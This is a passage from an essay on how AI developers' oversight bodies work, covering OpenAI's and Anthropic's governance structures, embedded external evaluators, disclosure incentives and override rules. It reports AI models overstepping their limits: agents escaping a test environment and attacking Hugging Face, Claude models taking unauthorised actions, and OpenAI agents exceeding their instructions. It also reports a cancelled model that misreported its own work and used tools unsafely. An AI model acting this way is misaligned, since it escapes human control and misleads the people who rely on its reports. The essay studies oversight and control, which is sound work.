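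Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed while safety-minded directors and researchers left, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare the episode with a dispute at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought that company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there.

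Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and in both the members took an unusually drastic step. Asking to delay a launch by four weeks would be less likely to set off a staff revolt. But the cases support Fried's narrower point that people who are hard to remove may use their powers in ways that destroy them.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since the October 2025 restructuring. Under conditions that the Delaware Department of Justice secured, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. However, when Gioino wrote about the foundation's directors in June 2026, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. If that board made a reckless decision, the power to remove its members would therefore lie mostly with the members themselves.

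The foundation's 26% stake in the company adds to the problem, because even a director who sits only on the foundation's board is responsible for a charity that grows richer when the company does well. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Fried thinks the current directors, whom he describes as Altman's choices, are unlikely to do anything drastic soon. He worries about their successors, who would be as free to act as the 2023 board was. People who want stricter safety oversight could worry about the same facts for the opposite reason, because directors close to the chief executive may never use their power to stop the company.

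Delaware's conditions kept the chair of the Safety and Security Committee off the company's board. They also gave the foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including that chair, who were not also directors of the company. Zico Kolter, the chair, was the first. The second is Paul Christiano. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported his appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Axios wrote that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

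Christiano is in a stronger position than most outside members. He has his own reputation in AI safety and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, so his career does not depend on pleasing OpenAI's executives. He did, however, lead alignment research at OpenAI when he worked there from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. This prevents him from judging OpenAI for two institutions, but the government loses his help with evaluations.

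Two directors who sit only on the foundation's board cannot outvote the others, but either can now object without being alone. The conditions would be stronger if they required most members of the Safety and Security Committee to have no seat on the company's board. The committee could then order a delay even if every director who sits on both boards opposed it.

### How Anthropic divides control

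Anthropic chose a different way to keep investors from controlling its mission, and its stock market listing in November 2026 made the details public. Its October prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
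| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Three of Anthropic's seven directors are elected by general vote, so the founders can choose all three if they agree. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

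The trust elects the other four directors, and its share never expires. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after telling the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its managers and investors, and they hold no equity, which removes the most obvious financial dependence. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, as Stokel-Walker reports,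 and each group of trustees has helped choose the next. Trustees also depend on their colleagues because terms last one year, and colleagues can quietly decline to renew someone they find difficult. Governors of the Federal Reserve, by contrast, serve terms of up to 14 years, partly to protect them from political pressure.

For one "designated" seat among the four directors the trust chooses, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's candidate and refer the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. This fits an earlier report in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) that employees would get shares with tie-breaking votes on some issues.

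Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power over the board therefore allows an executive to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's choice.

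The trust can fill three seats as it likes, the founders can fill three, and a dispute over the seventh may go to the staff. Empty seats also affect who controls the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the directors and who elected them. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had chosen, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, though it could have gained one by appointing a replacement.

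In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors the trust had elected, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

### Who can change or enforce the arrangement

Several parties must agree to change the structure, and outside accounts of those parties changed during 2026. In June, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Fried and Reiter wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. In early October, loops found no such power in the charter. Converting the trust's shares into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any way to end the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

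Anthropic filed that agreement later in the month. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, the power that Fried called a "kill switch" for investors now belongs largely to people inside the company. Either way, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders on general matters.

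If the trustees neglected their duties, somebody would have to go to court to enforce the agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside shareholders can do so only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year. They must also keep that level until the case ends. The founders' special share and any shares belonging to trustees do not count in the calculation.

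Few investors could meet this condition. Nobody who first bought shares in the offering can qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, hold non-voting Class N shares, which presumably do not count. Even if only half of the company's stock carried votes, 10% of the voting shares would be worth roughly $70 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. Large investment funds might reach 10% together, but they would have to remain a group for years.

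The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but all of them have reasons not to. Trustees are unlikely to sue themselves for being too passive, and the founders and managers may be content with a passive trust. OpenAI's foundation is different because it is a charity and Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are all of humanity.

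### What defenders and sceptics make of the trust

Defenders of the trust argue that directors of an ordinary company who put safety ahead of profit risk being sued by shareholders and losing their seats. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who designed the trust, presents it as an addition to this legal form that gives control of most board seats to people with no financial reason to prefer shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a similar explanation.

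Fried also prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's, for a less idealistic reason. He thinks trustees who know others can remove them will push the company in their direction without going too far, and so are more likely to last. But trustees who always stop before anyone objects may have very little effect.

Long before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained mainly that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. The filing answers much of the second complaint. Mowshowitz's objection is harder to answer. He expects the founders to run Anthropic while enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards, but he sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support his view, since none of the four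 is known mainly for AI safety research.

Kevin Frazier, the AI law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Appointing any oversight body involves this gamble, but the risk is greater here because outsiders have so little power to remove a bad trustee.

The structure protects Anthropic from its investors better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. If public shareholders demanded a reckless release, the founders could defeat them in a general vote, and the trust's directors could vote against the release on the board. If the founders themselves wanted the release, the trust would have to rely on its directors, and a fight over the designated seat could end in a vote of the employees. OpenAI's employees intervened in the 2023 dispute there and took the chief executive's side, but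 Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote. Many own shares that would lose value if a strict director held up a release, but many also joined because they took the dangers of AI seriously, and nobody yet knows how they would vote.

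## What the body knows and who tells it

Members who are free to object still need to know what is wrong with a plan. They usually get this information from the people who want their approval, because those people built the system, ran the tests and hold the results. At OpenAI, for example, the company leaders who decide on releases also brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations. The quality of this information largely determines the second term in the formula, the chance that members see a fault in a decision that reaches them.

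### How an accurate case can mislead

A project team can mislead a committee without writing anything false, because the team chooses which tests to mention and how to describe a borderline result.

An oversight committee could encourage full disclosure by treating every missing test as a failed one. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up disclosing everything. If buyers assume the worst about anyone who says nothing, every seller with something better than the worst product has a reason to speak up. But Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has any information to hide.

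Suppose 100 systems come before a committee, and 20 of them have a serious flaw that a certain test always reveals. Teams have run the test on 60% of the systems, flawed and sound alike, but they mention it only when the system passes. The committee receives 48 good results and 52 submissions that do not mention the test. All 20 flawed systems are among those 52, so a system without a result has a 38% chance of being flawed. The committee cannot tell which teams skipped the test and which are hiding a failure. If it required every team to submit a test result, it could identify all 20.

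An oversight body needs someone to read results critically, even when it receives all of them. In February 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report to make the case that its models pose little danger. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

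METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because further evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A committee that accepted Anthropic's case would have been right about this model for poor reasons, so it could easily be wrong about the next one.

### Getting facts the project team did not choose

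The most basic remedy is a right to see documents and question staff. The chair of OpenAI's committee has a right to the safety information that the company's directors receive, but that does not help with facts that never reach the directors. In the summer of 2026, the people leading the response to the crashed server did not know what colleagues had seen the agents doing in May. A committee would not have known to ask for a report on it. Members therefore also need a rule that requires staff to report certain events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, without being asked.

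An oversight committee needs someone to study the records it receives. The agents in OpenAI's hacking tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 194 hours, or roughly six months for a director who worked on it one full day a week. Software can search the records much faster, but somebody has to decide what to search for and check the results. The committee's own analysts can do this. Analysts on loan from the company may do it equally well, but they will later return to managers whose decisions they have questioned.

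Managers can also soften or drop a warning as they pass it upwards, a problem that direct reporting lines address. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA staff challenged the advice and the engineers' own managers reversed it. A presidential commission later found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers were still opposed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

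An AI developer could have its head of safety testing meet the oversight body regularly with no other executives in the room. The meetings should take place whether or not there is bad news, because if they happen only on request, asking for one looks like an accusation against the chief executive.

Internal auditors can check afterwards whether teams told the body the truth. They might take twenty past approvals and compare the figures in each submission with the original test logs. This comes too late to affect those twenty decisions, but a team that expects an audit has less reason to leave things out. Auditors are less useful for judging whether a team ran the right test, which takes technical knowledge that few of them have. They also depend on records, so they will miss anything staff noticed but didn't write down.

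### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have thought about this problem longer than AI developers have. Banks use mathematical models to price assets and predict losses, and a model's developers are poorly placed to see its faults. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

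According to the guidance, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and the bank does not pay them for approving models. They are competent if they have the technical skill to analyse and critique a model. Their influence comes from formal authority, their standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. The Thiokol engineers were competent and had a strong incentive to speak, but they did not have enough influence.

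The supervisors allowed developers to do some of the checking themselves, provided an independent person reviewed it critically. This is a sensible compromise for AI, since few people outside a developer can run its most demanding tests.

In April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Effective challenge still works as a checklist for reviewers of such systems if access to information is added to incentives, skill and influence. Bank reviewers can normally examine a model's data and code, so the supervisors could largely take access for granted. Reviewers of an AI developer may meet the other three conditions and still not know that a worrying test took place.

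### What OpenAI's committee has to work with

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looks competent, because Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are both technical experts. It also has influence, if Kolter's testimony about delayed releases is accurate. But its members may lack time. In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain pointed out that they were all part-time directors. It found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for its grantmaking and general operations. The nonprofit had also not yet appointed a chief executive.

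The restructuring agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the resources and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. The campaign therefore wants OpenAI to publish figures for the committee's funding and personnel, and to describe the committee's access to the company's technology. Outsiders could not track changes from year to year with only general assurances.

Despite the lack of public evidence, the committee could be getting help from the company's safety staff or from unnamed outside advisers. But its workload is growing, since OpenAI has also asked it to oversee the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. If part-time directors rely on employees' summaries for that task, they will mostly see what the employees under investigation thought worth including. The arrangements with outside evaluators that OpenAI announced in November give the committee at least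 one other source.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some evaluators already received more than the finished model. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR used internal documents the company shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, where it is easier to discover things the developer did not think to share.

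In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, because a firm that has invested so heavily in evaluation has a reason to avoid offending its client.

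METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what evaluators need, including expertise and independence, which Anthropic takes to mean holding no equity in the company. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, although those examiners represent a government that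 can punish the bank.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have separate tasks:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Six of its staff will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
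- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

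Goodfire's role is the least like oversight, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the role looked like contract work. The table compares the published terms of three of the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep from the public | What the evaluator can disclose about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
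| METR at Anthropic | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk staff; open conversations with employees | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
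| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Non-public information, and all results for models used only internally | What it asked to see and what OpenAI refused |

Critics say OpenAI's terms fall well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

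OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

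OpenAI has a fair point about the lack of standards, and it agreed to an inspection that the law did not require. But the limits on conversation are a serious weakness. An evaluator reading selected test results might never learn that two teams had seen the same strange behaviour, as they had before the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider would be most likely to find that out from casual conversations and old Slack messages.

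For six weeks, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has people from Transluce examining the company's tests who do not work for the executives the committee oversees. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which Transluce cannot publish. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype of this kind. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

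### Anthropic's August report and METR's reply

Anthropic's experience with METR in the autumn of 2026 shows how much can depend on one sentence a company writes about itself. Anthropic said publicly in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

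METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compared with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From Anthropic's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it left out the doubt readers most needed to know about.

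The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies if the company either observes or expects a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. On 5 November METR published two relevant documents. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. They agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

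The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the rate of progress. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace, and they attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold looked as if it "has already been crossed".

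On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The company and METR now agreed that the threshold already mattered, but not necessarily on the reason.

METR's reviews may have prompted the announcement, but the dates alone cannot show that. Anthropic had the underlying data all along and had admitted privately in August that the factor might exceed two. It was also about to sell shares to the public, which gives any company a strong reason to disclose important facts.

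Readers could not check much of METR's work, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to verify, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

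The project began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, and the company could redact any non-public information. It had kept even more control over another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, though it made no redactions. The embedded team's first reports will be a better test of the new terms. If Anthropic again removes most of the evidence about its research speed, those redactions will have to fit the categories it agreed in advance, and METR will be free to say whether they do.

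These redactions are a smaller problem for Anthropic's directors, who can presumably ask for the private version. METR's work helps them by giving them a different description of the same data, from people who did not write the company's case.

### Whether staff can speak freely

All of these channels depend on employees who are willing to say what they know. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches. They also struggled to show results, because the companies rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from knowledge and colleagues they relied on. The researchers concluded that people who raised ethical problems took on great personal risk, especially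 if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

This interview study cannot show how common such problems are, and the industry has changed a great deal since 2023. But it explains how an organisation can lose a warning without anyone suppressing it. If a company breaks up a team after a launch, the person who remembers why an earlier test looked wrong may no longer work with anyone who needs to know.

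OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of personal risk. The company announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

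The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, although talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public does not have the evidence to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. A developer has to protect some information, and a well-meaning researcher can still share too much. But other employees need to know which conversations could get them fired. If they cannot tell, the cautious choice is to avoid talking to evaluators at all, even about matters the company would have been happy to discuss.

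A modest increase in employees' caution can make a danger much less likely to be reported. Suppose five employees know about a danger and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, at least one will speak up 83% of the time. If each person's chance drops to 10%, the figure falls to 41%. Colleagues who share a fear tend to stay silent together, which would make a report less likely still.

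Protected disclosure is meant to reduce that fear. The law protects some people who report dangers, but an organisation can also promise in writing that staff may take any safety concern straight to the oversight body, and it can keep their names from their managers. OpenAI's assessors are a poor substitute for such a route. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The Safety and Security Committee would be a more natural place to take a confidential warning, but its part-time directors would struggle to read and investigate warnings without staff of their own.

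## What happens after the body says no

Even if a warning reaches the committee and its members refuse to approve the plan, the people who want to go ahead may find a way around the refusal. They can treat it as a suggestion, meet a vague condition only on paper, find someone senior to overrule the committee, carry on without telling anyone, or change the rule that the committee relied on. The last term in the formula, the chance that an objection holds, depends on how difficult each of these is.

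### From a refusal to an override

Suppose a company's CV-scoring software wrongly rejects 50% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men. If the minutes record only that the committee "expressed concern", the head of recruitment can honestly report that the committee didn't prohibit anything. A usable record includes what the company may not do, which version of the software this covers and what evidence persuaded the members.

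The record also needs a condition for resuming that other people can check. For example, it could require that the gap between women and men be no more than five percentage points in a new test on 400 qualified applicants of each sex. This is clearer than "make the tool fairer", because people could disagree about whether that had been done. A tool with a true gap of ten points would still pass the test by luck about 7% of the time. If the vendor can repeat the test with new applicants until the tool passes, the chance of success within five attempts is about 30%. The committee should therefore limit the number of attempts or count all the results together.

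AI developers have set some conditions for resuming work that staff can check, and others that only leaders can judge. In 2026 Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. It said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", the Associated Press reported.

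Committees make mistakes, so most organisations will want someone to be able to overrule them. That should be one named person with no stake in the project. Sharma proposes recording who made each override, and why, before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. Whoever overrules the committee then has to state which harm they are prepared to risk before they know how the launch went.

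The override should then go automatically to a higher authority, usually a committee of the board, with enough time to reverse it. The directors can step in if they hear of it five working days before the launch, but not if they hear that morning.

Software can enforce a few refusals without anyone having to insist. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools enforce its 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts with an automatic pause. Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. After an automatic stop, the people who want to continue have to justify doing so. Automatic stops work for events that software can recognise, but a person still has to defend a committee's judgement that the evidence is too weak.

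Finally, ignoring the committee has to carry a penalty. Suppose an executive will receive a $200,000 bonus for launching on time and sees a one-in-four chance that anyone will notice a skipped review. Cancelling the bonus would be too weak a deterrent, because the executive would still gain $150,000 on average by skipping the review. To deter someone who considers only money, the penalty would have to exceed $800,000. If auditors checked every launch and caught nine bypasses in ten, a penalty of about $222,000 would be enough. Better detection is usually more practical than enormous fines, and an employer can also stop paying bonuses for launch dates.

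### Who pays for the delay

A company that cannot afford to wait will probably override an objection, however good its procedures are. In October 2026 Sharma proposed that, before approving a launch, boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. The exercise would show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash, its financial forecasts and its staff's pay.

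For example, a small developer might pay $12 million a month for reserved computing capacity and $8 million for staff, and have $45 million to spare until its new model earns money. It could hold the model back for about 68 days. If a committee asked for 90 days of further testing, the company would have to borrow or make cuts, and the person with the override would know it. With another $15 million in reserve, the company could afford the delay, though it would still be expensive.

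The proposal comes from an opinion piece, and there is no evidence yet that companies which do this pause more often. Sharma calls the 90 days a stress test, not a universal standard. The exercise could backfire if it gives managers a precise figure for the cost of delay and nobody estimates the cost of the harm a pause could prevent. Its main advantage is that the board learns what a pause would cost before promising customers a date.

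A delay is also less disruptive if the people it affects have other useful work to do. Anthropic's engineers could work on security during its earlier pause. Managers at a company with one product and no other work for its staff would feel pressure to resume much sooner.

### Axon and the limits of resignation

Advisers who lose an argument and have no other powers can still resign. The best-known example in AI is the ethics board that Axon set up in 2018.

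The board's first report, in June 2019, concluded that face recognition was not yet reliable enough to justify its use on police body cameras. At a minimum, the board wanted much greater accuracy and equally good performance across races, ethnicities and genders. Axon agreed not to put face matching on its cameras for the time being. This is a point in favour of advisory bodies, although Axon may also have had commercial reasons for caution.

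In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only when they might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also described the controls that a responsible trial would need and started work on a public report.

On 24 May a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never studied that use. Members who heard about the announcement shortly beforehand had pleaded with Axon to hold back. Nine board members then resigned, saying they had lost faith in the company as a responsible partner. By the time their resignations became public on 6 June,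 Smith had paused the project.

The resignations seem to have achieved what the vote did not, although many other people were criticising the plan at the same time. A company benefits from the reputations of its advisory board's members, and it loses that benefit when they publicly resign. But members can resign only once, and resigning works best when the public has heard of the product. A director who resigned over a secret test might be unable to explain why.

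Resignation also leaves nobody to enforce the board's earlier advice. Axon later created a new advisory council, and in December 2025 it began a trial of face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore the cameras, and software compared the faces they recorded with a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. Officers received no alerts on patrol, because staff checked the matches afterwards. Axon described the trial as early field research, not a product launch. Edmonton's police put off any decision on further use until 2026.

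Face recognition had improved a lot since 2019, so the trial did not necessarily contradict the old board's advice. But most of the people who had set the conditions were gone, and Axon could decide for itself whether the technology now met them. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. The board's advice might have had a more lasting effect if Axon had promised in 2019 that independent testers would judge the technology's accuracy and publish their results before any street trial.

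### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra rather than delay it, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company planned to concentrate on making later, more capable models safer.

The evidence came from OpenAI's own researchers, who raised concerns during internal testing. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the Wall Street Journal, Zeff (2026) reported that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. However, it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

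Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether an oversight body or its executives made it.

OpenAI had aimed to launch GPT-6.1 in October, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next model, on 17 November. Customers therefore got a new top model about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the larger version as the company's new model for the hardest projects. Cancelling GPT-6.1 probably cost much less than it sounds, because a replacement was so close and some of the work may have gone into it. OpenAI has not published the cost in lost sales or wasted training.

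The cancellation also seems to go beyond OpenAI's written rules. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and on staying within its instructions. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety testing after determining that its hacking abilities could reach the framework's "Critical" level. It then limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Outsiders can compare that decision with a published threshold, but for GPT-6.1 Astra they have only Jain's statement that it fell short of a bar.

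### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several pauses on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies needed to slow down enough to develop it safely. News reports conflated some of the measures. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described the six-week pause as a delay to a public release, but it applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a new model.

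| Decision | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
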